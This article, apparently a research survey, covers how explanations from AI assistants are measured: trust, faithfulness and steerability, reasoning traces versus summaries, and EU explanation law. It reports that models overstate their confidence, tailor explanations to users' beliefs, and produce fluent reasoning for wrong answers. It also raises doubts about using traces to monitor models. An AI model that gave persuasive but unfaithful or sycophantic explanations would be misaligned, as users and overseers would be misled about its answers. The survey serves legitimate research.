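# Explanations in AI Assistants: User Trust, Faithfulness and Steerability

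## What an AI explanation is, and how trust, faithfulness and steerability are measured

In the study of AI assistants, an explanation is any reason that comes with an answer and bears on why the system gave it or why a reader should believe it. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They readily give reasons, such as a paragraph of justification, a summary of the reasoning that preceded the answer, links to web pages, or a statement of how certain the answer is. People use these reasons to decide whether to accept an answer, often on matters they cannot check themselves.

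Researchers ask whether explanations help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, whether the stated reasons match what produced the answer (faithfulness), and whether explanations make an assistant easier to steer. A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. For example, an accurate account of how a model reached its answer can fail to help a reader, and an account made up afterwards can still include a fact that reveals an error.

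### From printed rules to prose

Programs that explain themselves go back to the 1970s. MYCIN, a Stanford system that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, stored its medical knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. A doctor could type WHY when the program asked for a laboratory result, or HOW after it reached a conclusion, and MYCIN printed the rules involved. These explanations were faithful almost by construction, because MYCIN displayed the same rules it ran. They did not include the medical reasons for the rules, which MYCIN's builders had mostly left out of the program.

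Neural networks have no such rules to print, because their behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights set during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces attempts to interpret these networks, including saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output, and probing classifiers, which are small models trained to predict a property such as a word's grammatical role from a network's internal activity. LIME, a feature-importance method from 2016, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It alters the input many times, records how the prediction changes, fits a simple surrogate model to the results and presents the surrogate's weights as the importance of each word. The output is easy for a lay reader to follow, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that the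 computation required limits LIME's use on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

These methods also started a debate about whether something that looks like an explanation is one, and that debate has carried over to language models. Around 2019 it was about attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word of the input contributes at a given step of the computation. Barez and colleagues connect the debate over attention weights to the earlier one about saliency maps.

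Language models then made a much easier method possible, which was to ask the model for an explanation. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. OpenAI built the practice into its o1 models in September 2024, and the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that developers would pay for the new "reasoning tokens" without seeing them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) argue in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that language models changed the problem. In their account, earlier researchers had narrow, reliable systems that users could not understand, and wanted users to trust them more. A language model produces a fluent explanation for anything, with no guarantee that the answer is right, so more trust is no longer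 an obvious goal.

### One question, five kinds of explanation

*Thinking*, a page in the developer documentation of Claude's maker, Anthropic, uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The answer is 21. An AI assistant could give a user this answer with any of five kinds of explanation. What each kind can reveal depends on when the system produces it and from what.

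The model writes the *reasoning trace* before the answer, then uses both the question and the trace as input when it writes the answer. The trace can therefore influence the answer, but it does not have to. A model may also arrive at 21 through internal computation that never appears in the text, and Palod and colleagues point to experiments in which traces without meaningful content still led to correct answers.

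A *reasoning summary* is a rewrite of the trace. For the divisor question Anthropic prints one that names Euclid's algorithm and lists its steps:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last remainder before zero is 21. If the raw trace also contained a false start or an expression of doubt, this summary would not show it. Anthropic states that a different model writes the summary and that the reasoning model never receives it. The summary therefore plays no part in producing the answer, although it may appear on screen first and look like the answer's source. It can be no more faithful than the trace, and it is less faithful if the rewrite drops or smooths over anything.

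A *post-hoc explanation* is written after the answer is fixed, by the same model or another one, using the question and the answer. It might justify 21 by prime factors: 1071 is 3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and 462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, so they share 3 × 7. That is correct, and perhaps clearer than Euclid's algorithm, but it doesn't describe how a model that used Euclid's algorithm reached the answer. If the model had answered 7 instead, a post-hoc explanation could be that 7 divides both numbers, since 1071 is 7 × 153 and 462 is 7 × 66. That is true, but the answer is still wrong because 153 and 66 share another factor of 3. Palod and colleagues also study a version that gives arguments both for and against the answer, which could reveal the missing 3.

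A *self-explanation* is an explanation of an answer written by the model that gave the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues also use the term for reasoning traces. They doubt that self-explanations amount to introspection. The model produces the explanation by the same process that produced the answer, and it has no separate information about that process to draw on. Asking a model for reasons can also change its answer.

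*Sources* come from outside the model. A search tool retrieves documents, the model writes with their text as input, and links appear beside the claims. In its guidance for developers, OpenAI recommends citing only documents the system has retrieved, attaching each citation to the claim it supports, and labelling inferences separately. In the divisor example, a link to an encyclopedia article on Euclid's algorithm would support the method but not the arithmetic. A reader can open a source and check the claim against it, but the link is not evidence that the model made the claim because of that page.

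The last kind is *stated confidence*, such as "I'm 95% sure" or a vaguer phrase. This is also text that the model generates, but it contains no reasons. It helps only if the stated confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Xiong and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, found that models often overstate their confidence, especially on tasks that need specialised knowledge.

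### What assistants show in late 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all hide the raw reasoning trace from users of their hosted models and offer a summary instead. The documents showing this cover the API, which developers use to build products on a model, and developers who receive a summary may choose not to show it to their users.

Anthropic restricts access to reasoning the most. In documentation covering Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, it says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought and that it summarises reasoning partly to prevent misuse. On its recent models, developers must request even the summary. By default, the response contains an empty summary field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer's software sends back to continue the conversation. A user who asks Claude to write its internal reasoning into the answer may get a refusal, which the system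 categorises as "reasoning_extraction".

OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, written for the GPT-5.5 generation, describes a similar opt-in. Its sample request asks for the capital of France. The returned summary is about seventy words long, and most of it concerns the style of the reply, including whether to add a hint of the city's charm and why to keep it short. Apart from a remark that the fact is well known, nothing in the summary would help a reader judge whether Paris is right. The opt-in carried over to the next generation, since Vercel, which gives developers access to many models, publishes code for requesting reasoning summaries from GPT-6 Astra. However, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation on tests by Britain's AI safety institute, in which up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber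 tasks.

In the ChatGPT app, reasoning no longer always comes before the answer. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a response may begin while the system continues thinking, with more detail to follow. Any reasoning that comes after the first lines of the answer cannot have shaped them.

Google follows the same pattern. In its guide *Gemini thinking*, the developer switches on "thought summaries", which are condensed versions of the raw thoughts. A Japanese edition, *Gemini の思考*, which names the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, adds that every reasoning step carries an encrypted signature. It also says that the summary is optional and can be empty, for instance when the model did little reasoning.

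Raw traces remain available from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, such as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI states in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* that its hosted models will not offer raw traces for the time being. This affects how researchers can compare traces with summaries. Palod and colleagues, for example, had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini condense traces from R1, so their participants read an imitation of a commercial summary. The companies' own summarisers may do better or worse.

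### Measuring what people do with an answer

*Trust* is the user's belief that an answer or a system is right, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. *Reliance* is the act of adopting the AI's answer. A user can have one without the other, such as when they give an assistant a low rating but copy its answer because nothing better is available. *Overreliance* is adopting the AI's answer when it is wrong. *Error recovery* is rejecting the wrong answer and choosing the right one. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the wrong answer also selects the right one, but on the divisor question, a user who rejects 7 still has to find 21.

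*Discrimination* is the percentage of right answers a user accepts minus the percentage of wrong answers they accept. A perfect score is 100 points, and a score of zero means the user accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

Suppose an AI gives ten answers, six right and four wrong, and a user accepts or rejects each one. The table shows the same user's decisions with no explanations, with explanations that merely persuade, and with explanations that inform.

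| | No explanations | Persuasive | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 6) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 4) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Answers judged correctly (of 10) | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Discrimination | 67% − 50% = 17 points | 100% − 100% = 0 points | 100% − 25% = 75 points |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 2 of 6 = 33% | 4 of 10 = 40% | 1 of 7 = 14% |

Persuasive explanations raise the number of answers the user accepts from six to ten, and a trust questionnaire would very likely record a success. But the user accepts two more right answers and two more wrong ones, so the number of correct judgments stays at six and a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong. Informative explanations raise acceptance only to seven, so a researcher who measured trust or acceptance alone would rank the persuasive explanations, which are useless, above the informative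 ones, which are useful.

Counting correct judgments is safer, but it has a trap of its own. Let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers the user accepts and *b* the share of wrong answers the user accepts. Then

correct judgments = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*), and discrimination = *a* − *b*.

If an explanation raises *a* and *b* by the same amount *d*, discrimination does not change, but the share of correct judgments changes by (2*p* − 1)*d*. For example, if an assistant is right 90% of the time and a user accepts half of its answers at random, persuading the user to accept every answer raises correct judgments from 50% to 90%, although the user has learned nothing about any particular answer. The gain is real, but a label reading "usually right" would have produced the same one.

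This is why Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. When *p* is one half, the extra term vanishes and correct judgments depend only on discrimination. They argue that when an AI is nearly perfect, people who believe everything are rarely wrong, so every kind of explanation appears to work. The even split makes the study somewhat less realistic, since most people who ask an assistant everyday questions probably don't find errors in half its answers.

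The last row of the table shows what Palod and colleagues call *false trust*, the share of wrong answers among those a user judges correct. It also should not be reported alone, because a user who accepted one right answer and rejected the other nine would score a perfect 0% while judging only five of the ten correctly. Palod and colleagues therefore report it with *precision*, which is 100% minus false trust, and *recall*, the share of right answers the user accepts.

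Measures that combine precision and recall can move in opposite directions, depending on how they weight the two. The most common, F1, weights them equally. In the ten-answer example, it rises from 0.67 to 0.75 with the persuasive explanations, because the rise to full recall outweighs the loss of precision. F0.5, which gives precision more weight, falls slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65. Palod and colleagues report both, and recommend F0.5 when believing a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

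*Calibration* is how closely a model's or user's confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it labels 80% certain. Even perfect calibration may not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. If the AI in the example labeled all ten of its answers "60% certain", it would be perfectly calibrated, but the user would not know which four to reject.

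### Measuring the explanation itself

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is true of the model. Researchers measure it by collecting ratings or by comparing the model's explanation with one a person wrote for the same case. Herrewijnen and colleagues find both methods too crude. A layperson may be convinced by a medical explanation that a doctor can see is partly made up. People who agree that a post is hate speech may also give different reasons, so a single reference explanation is a poor standard for such contested questions.

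*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what produced the answer. It is independent of plausibility, as the factoring account of 21 shows, and of correctness. For example, a trace might contain the mistake 462 = 3 × 147 + 11 and conclude that 462 and 147 share no divisor above 1. If that mistake led to the wrong answer, the trace is entirely faithful, and it is useful because a reader can find the error.

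Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a plain-language record of the model's computation to compare with the explanation, so researchers mostly test it by intervening. If an explanation credits the answer to a certain phrase in the prompt, they delete or change the phrase and see whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this method suits language models badly. The same prompt can produce different answers on two runs, and an edit as trivial as removing a comma can change the result. A model may also keep predicting a review's sentiment after every word that expresses sentiment has been removed, though they grant that the unchanged answer can itself be evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. Their objections apply most strongly to tests that rely on one run and one edit. Repeating the runs and comparing the results with those of edits that shouldn't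 matter would address much of the criticism.

*Simulatability* is how well someone can predict a model's answers to new inputs after reading its explanations. The two accounts of 21 lead to different predictions. Euclid's algorithm is fast even for enormous numbers, whereas factoring them can be very slow, so a reader who believed the factoring account would expect the model to fail on some pairs that a reader who believed the Euclid account would expect it to solve. Trying such pairs shows which account gives better predictions. Herrewijnen and colleagues set the concept aside as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, but it is practical because anyone with access to the model can run the test without looking inside it.

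### Measuring steerability

*Steerability* is how reliably a user can get the behaviour they want by instructing, correcting or editing. In interpretability research, "steering" often means changing a model's internal activity directly, which users of an assistant normally cannot do.

The companies treat steerability as a product feature and sometimes connect it to explanations. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a function for sending the model a correction while it is still working, without losing what it has finished. According to the same guide, when something in an instruction file makes the model stop unexpectedly, the developer can tell it to name the file, quote the line responsible, and separate what the line requires from its own interpretation. The developer can then rewrite the line. Google advises developers who get an unexpected answer to read the thought summary to see how the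 model broke down the task, and then use that to correct it.

Both pieces of advice assume that the stated reason is the real one. If a developer rewrites a line that did not cause the pause, the assistant will pause again. To measure whether explanations help, a researcher has to define the desired behaviour in advance, then count how often users obtain it, or how many attempts they need, with and without the explanation. The group without explanations is essential because people often succeed just by rephrasing a request and trying again.

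Editing a reasoning trace is the most direct test of whether it drives the answer, because changing a trace that does should change the answer. Users of hosted assistants can rarely run this test. Claude, for example, returns an empty reasoning field by default. If a developer writes text into that field and sends it back, Anthropic's servers ignore the text and restore the original reasoning from the encrypted copy.

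## Four views of what explanations do for users

Researchers who agree on how to measure trust, faithfulness and steerability still disagree about what explanations do for users. Some hold that explanations let users check answers. Others hold that explanations mainly persuade, that a model's explanation of its own behavior is not a report of its computation, or that an explanation's value depends on what the user can do with it. Few people hold only one of these views. For example, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University argues both that explanations persuade and that reasoning traces are not reports of a model's computation.

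### Explanations let people check answers

A person who gets an answer without reasons can solve the problem again, accept the answer on faith or ignore it. Solving it again defeats the purpose of asking, and someone who always accepts or always ignores answers treats right and wrong ones alike. An explanation can give the person a better option if it makes checking the answer easier than finding it. If the answer passes the check, the person has good reason to trust it, because a wrong answer would have failed.

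Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone decide whether to take an AI's advice only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. In their main example, an AI answers whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit, and highlights the path it found. Finding a path may mean trying many dead ends, but following a highlighted one takes time only in proportion to its length. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which nobody knows a fast general method of finding a solution, although anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match.

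Being able to check pays off even when the AI is poor. Suppose the AI is right on a share *p* of problems, the user alone would be right on a share *h*, and the explanation lets the user recognise every right answer. The user accepts those answers and works on the rest unaided. If the AI's failures are no harder for the user than other problems, the two together are right on a share

*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

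Fok and Weld give the example of an image-labelling AI that is right only 10% of the time. With its help, a user who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82%, and a user who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%. If the AI were right 60% of the time, the weaker user would reach 80%. In each case the user and AI together do better than either alone, which researchers call *complementary performance*.

Few explanations are as easy to check as a path through a maze. Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree and illustrate this with variations on the maze. Highlighting 90% of the path would probably still save the user enough effort to help. If the highlighted path runs through a wall, the user can see that the explanation is bad, but another route may exist. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest route, a path to one exit hardly helps, because the user still has to find the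 best routes to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to all three would help. The wrong answer of 7 in the divisor example is hard to check for a similar reason, because confirming that 7 divides both numbers does not rule out a larger common divisor.

The same explanation format can work for one question and fail for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source, giving Einstein's birthplace as Ulm, settles where he was born. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't settle whether the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible, so the AI can give a credible reason for a wrong answer. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a user who spots the bad reason may then reject the answer. Even a user who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch. Users can't check some answers when they are given,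 however good the explanation, such as a prediction of whether a defendant will commit another crime. Users also need to know enough to recognise a correct answer.

Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct a justification afterwards. That justification is unfaithful, but a listener can still use it to check the answer. A complete list of the weights in a large linear model would be faithful but almost useless to someone deciding one case. They accept that faithful explanations may help users learn over time what an AI can do, and their claim does not cover debugging or auditing.

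They also question whether a user who accepts a wrong answer has necessarily done anything wrong. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure user should defer to the AI, even in the rare cases when it is wrong. They would therefore judge reliance by what the user could expect beforehand. By that standard, a good track record can justify trust without any explanation, and an explanation adds something only if it helps the user identify the wrong answers.

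### The right to an explanation in EU law

European law gives some people a right to reasons they can check. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The annex covers uses such as hiring, marking exams, scoring credit, assessing eligibility for benefits and examining asylum applications. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

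The case for such a right is that people cannot contest reasons they do not know. If a bank refuses a loan mainly because of a missed payment, an applicant who learns this can check whether the payment was missed. Article 86 requires the bank to supply the explanation, but does not require an account of the model's computation. It does not cover someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home, because no organisation has made a decision about them.

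An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), provides safeguards for decisions "based solely on automated processing". Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes a paradox in that wording. Hospitals keep a clinician in charge to protect patients, but the clinician's involvement may weaken a patient's claim to an explanation because the decision is no longer purely automated. Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be purely automated, but it covers only Annex III. That annex includes emergency triage and eligibility for healthcare services, but not scan-reading programs that count as high-risk because they are medical devices, which fall under Annex I. Ankolekar also notes that neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice.

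The start date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as both Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) and Data Protection Report (2026) confirm. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the wording of Article 86. The article is also not in the postponed sections, so under the Act's general rule it has applied since 2 August 2026.

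The Article 86 right to an explanation may have little practical force before December 2027, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. Article 111 also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The article that sets the dates does not mention Article 86, so this is an interpretation of how the provisions fit together, and a court could disagree. Enforcement is also uncertain. A person who gets no explanation can complain to a national market surveillance authority, but Data Protection Report observed in July that most member states were not on track to designate theirs by the August deadline.

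### Explanations persuade

People who think explanations mainly persuade point to a stage of language model training called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards responses that human raters prefer. Raters can tell whether a response reads well even when they can't tell whether it is right. Palod and colleagues add that a satisfying explanation leaves readers feeling that they understand how the AI reasoned. They speculate that this kind of training makes models very good at producing that feeling, in which case a wrong answer would come with reasons as fluent as those for a right answer.

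Between people, fluent reasons carry some information, because a person usually finds it harder to give a coherent argument for a wrong result than for a right one. How much they carry is a matter of probability:

odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before reading × (chance of such a convincing explanation if the answer is right ÷ chance if it is wrong).

Suppose an assistant is right 60% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2. If it gives a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, a convincing explanation doesn't make an answer more likely to be right, and the reader should still put the chance at 60%. If it gave one for only 45% of its wrong answers, a convincing explanation would double the odds to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. The worry is that language models give convincing explanations for wrong answers about as often as for right ones,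 while readers treat a convincing explanation as evidence that the answer is right.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to reasoning traces in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens*. Developers typically train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which doesn't guarantee that the steps before them are valid. The traces resemble human scratch work, but phrases like "hmm", "aha" and "wait a minute" may only imitate how people write when they work through a problem. Readers see these familiar phrases and assume the reasoning is sound. They can seldom check it, because models such as DeepSeek's R1 write pages of text even for small problems.

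DeepSeek also worked to make the traces readable. An earlier version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so the company added training data and filtering before it released R1. Kambhampati and colleagues object that such work makes a trace look more like reasoning without making its steps more valid. They consider this dangerous because people ask these models for answers they do not have and may be unable to verify. They warn that the industry could end up with systems that "exploit the cognitive flaws of users".

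Fok and Weld mention two of those flaws: confirmation bias, in which people accept reasons that fit what they already believe, and anchoring, in which their later judgments stay close to an answer they saw early. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models tend to agree with their users, so a model may adapt its explanation to the user's beliefs.

Kambhampati and colleagues want trust to come from verifying the solution itself. The verifier can be the user or a third party, such as a program that checks solutions to one type of problem. Palod and colleagues also see promise in explanations that argue both for and against an answer. They compare these to peer review, where reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and leave the decision to someone else. They therefore object mostly to one-sided reasons that the reader cannot check.

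Persuasion can be useful. Fok and Weld point out that when the law requires a human to decide but the AI is more accurate, an explanation that increases acceptance can raise their joint accuracy towards the AI's. As with the label reading "usually right", the gain comes from the AI's overall accuracy, and the user learns nothing about the answer at hand.

### A model's account of itself is not a report

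An explanation can mislead users about where an answer came from even if it persuades nobody. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that reasoning traces are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". A trace is insufficient if its steps are readable but differ from what decided the answer, and unnecessary if researchers can understand the model another way, such as by examining its internal activity. They grant that writing out steps often improves performance, but they object to treating the resulting impression of transparency as actual transparency.

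Kambhampati and colleagues discuss the "aha moment" that DeepSeek's researchers admired in R1. When a person says "aha", something has usually just changed in their mind. They argue that the model has no such internal state, and that the only difference in its next step of computation is that the input now includes "aha". This is one of their weaker arguments, because a model does a great deal of computation before it produces each token, and something in that computation made "aha" likely. Whether it resembled a realisation is unknown, and the wording of the trace is not enough to tell.

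They make a better argument about why traces could help a model without describing its reasoning. For a task *T*, let *PA* be some text added to the prompt, and let LLM(*x*) be the model's output for input *x*. Sol(*y*, *T*) means that *y* solves *T*. The added text is helpful if

P(Sol(LLM(*T* + *PA*), *T*)) > P(Sol(LLM(*T*), *T*)).

The inequality means that the model is more likely to solve the task with the added text than without it. The text does not have to be readable or contain steps that lead logically to the answer. Training that rewards only right answers will favour any text that satisfies the inequality. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that reasoning traces may be additions of this kind, which models learn to write for themselves. They call the idea speculative, but even the possibility weakens the common inference that, because models do better when they write a trace first,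 a reader can learn from the trace how the model got its answer.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025), by members of the same group, argues that it is unwise to rely on traces to monitor models in safety-critical settings until there is more than circumstantial evidence that the traces correspond to internal computation. Kambhampati and colleagues limit their claims to what users can read in raw traces, and do not object to research on how the tokens help the model. They also exempt tool calls, such as a command to another program, because these have effects outside the model and so must mean something there.

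Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, separates three explanations of why extra text helps, each with its own prediction:

- The written steps do the work. In that case, changing a relevant step should change the answer, even when the amount of computation stays the same.
- The extra computation does the work, whatever the text. Other ways of spending the same computation should then help about as much.
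- Hidden states, meaning the numerical activity inside the model, do the work. The model should then often settle on an answer before the text gets there, and changing those states should change the reasoning even where the text shows nothing.

Wang favours the default assumption that a model's reasoning happens in its hidden states, and regards the visible text as "only a partial interface" to them. The exception is a task that requires the model to write out its steps, such as one where a separate program computes the answer from what the model writes. In that case, the written steps help produce the answer.

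The main reply is that a partial account can still be informative. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that critics confuse incompleteness with unfaithfulness. They are responding to a common test in which researchers put a hint in the prompt and call a trace unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint that affected the answer. Any trace has to leave things out, because a language model's computation is spread across many components and a trace is a single sequence of words.

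A doctor might explain a diagnosis by pointing to a fever and a rash without mentioning that a colleague's remark also influenced her. The patient can still learn from this explanation, and may correctly guess that she would have thought differently without the rash. But if the remark would have led her to the same diagnosis whatever the symptoms, the fever and the rash do not explain her diagnosis. An incomplete explanation can therefore still be useful if the omitted factor was one influence among several, but not if that factor decided the answer, as when a user hints at a wrong answer and the model writes a page of calculation that arrives at it.

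### An explanation is worth what the user can do with it

People who hold the fourth view would judge explanations by whether they let users correct mistakes and make better decisions. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to plan a trip, and it suggests a train at six in the morning "because you need to arrive by nine". If the meeting is actually at eleven, the stated reason lets the traveller correct the mistake in a few words, without knowing how language models work.

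Herrewijnen and colleagues call this quality *actionability*. They want people to evaluate a model's explanation as an argument, which is useful because it can reveal assumptions, uncertainties and alternatives. In one of their examples, a medical system presents the clinical evidence for and against several possible diagnoses and leaves the choice to the doctor. In another, different models generate arguments for different positions to help a group deliberate. Variation between these explanations gives the group more to consider, although it would be a fault if they were meant as reports.

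They would also use language models to translate the output of more technical interpretability methods for lay readers. Such a translation can leave out or invent causes, so they ask for constrained prompts, fixed formats and a step that checks the result. They do not think explanations are enough for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions entirely on their own.

Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose AI system gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of malignancy, along with a heat map of the regions it focused on. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist cannot answer from that output. More technical detail would probably not help, because too much can lead patients to defer to the doctor. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to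 perform badly, and what the alternatives are. Hospitals would then ask both whether patients received an explanation and whether they can use it, which they could test by questioning patients after the appointment.

Herrewijnen and colleagues write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so they do not treat actionability as a substitute for faithfulness. This seems to conflict with their advice to read explanations as arguments rather than as faithful accounts, but the conflict mostly disappears once one distinguishes acting on the world from acting on the assistant. A doctor who reads that a patient's potassium is high can look up the laboratory result, regardless of why the model mentioned it. The traveller is trying to change what the assistant does, and if the stated reason was not the real one, acting on it may change nothing, as when the developer rewrites the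 wrong line of an instruction file.

### Where the views fit together

Several of these claims are compatible because verifiability concerns an explanation's relation to the question and faithfulness its relation to the model. The explanation that factors 21 can let a reader check the answer while misdescribing how the model reached it, so Fok and Weld can be right about it without contradicting Barez and colleagues.

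The arguments about checking and persuasion also apply to different readers. Palod and colleagues deliberately study people who cannot verify the answer, and Fok and Weld would expect explanations to do little for such people. Both teams think trust should follow from checking the solution, although they differ on how often a model's text makes that check easier. Fok and Weld also discuss systems that offer evidence for and against several options. Palod and colleagues propose a similar design to reduce false trust, and Herrewijnen and colleagues propose one to support decisions.

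Other disagreements are real. A company cannot consistently present a trace as a view of the model's thinking while accepting that it isn't one. The views also lead to different advice on training. Kambhampati and colleagues would let developers optimise traces purely for accuracy, even if the result no longer looked like language. Anyone hoping to find errors in a trace, correct its assumptions or use it to monitor the model would then be unable to read it. Whether this would be a serious loss depends on how much people can do with traces now.

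### The questions in dispute

The remaining disagreements are largely about facts, and experiments can address them.

1. *Do explanations improve discrimination?* If they help people check answers, users should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If they only persuade, users should accept more of both.

2. *Who benefits?* The verifiability argument favours readers who know enough to check an explanation but could not easily have found the answer alone. Experts may not need the help, and novices may be unable to use it. An expert could also be misled, if the explanation sounds like a colleague.

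3. *Which forms help people catch errors?* Candidates include sources, stated confidence, arguments on both sides, and steps short enough to check. Someone who thinks that all fluent text persuades would expect the differences between forms to be small.

4. *Are the stated reasons the ones that produced the answer?* Critics of reasoning traces expect important factors to be missing, or the stated steps to have little influence. Their opponents expect many traces to be incomplete but still connected to the answer.

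5. *Do explanations help people predict what a model will do, and can training improve this?* An incomplete account could pass this test, but one that merely sounds right should fail.

6. *Do users get the behaviour they want more reliably when they see the assistant's reasons?* The traveller's correction suggests that they could. The benefit may be small if the assumptions people correct had no effect on the answer.

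7. *Does editing an explanation change what the model does?* It should if the written steps do the work. If hidden states do most of it, the model may give the answer it would have given anyway.

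## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

Researchers began testing whether explanations improve discrimination before ChatGPT existed, and the early results were discouraging.

### Before chatbots

By 2021 many experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed these experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* and noticed that in nearly all of them, the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When an AI is that much more accurate than its users, explanations can raise their scores just by persuading them to follow its advice.

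Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. The explanations for the reviews were highlighted words chosen by LIME or by a person. Those for the LSAT questions were short written arguments based on a preparation book. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, a harder baseline to improve on than the answer alone.

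On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time unaided and 89% with the AI's answer and confidence. When the words behind the AI's answer were also highlighted, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out on average.

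The book reviews were an exception. There, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5% on questions the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on the AI less. After every question, participants were told whether they had been right, which users of an assistant often aren't.

Two members of the team, Fok and Weld, later argued that explanations help only when they make an answer easier to verify. Highlighted words seldom do that. The LSAT arguments did not help either, and they are harder to dismiss as a crude older method because they were fluent prose much like a chatbot's.

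### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compares people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to an answer. People who read the model's default explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

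Adjusting the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's internal confidence improved people's judgments in two ways. Their overall confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second improvement is more important, because better calibration alone does not help people decide which answers to doubt. It also means that the wording must have differed between right and wrong answers, and so conveyed some of the information in the model's internal confidence.

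The method is limited for the same reason. If a model is internally sure of a wrong answer, matching the wording to its confidence will make that answer sound sure. Steyvers and colleagues also measured how confident people were in the answers, not whether they relied on them.

### Explanations of visual puzzles

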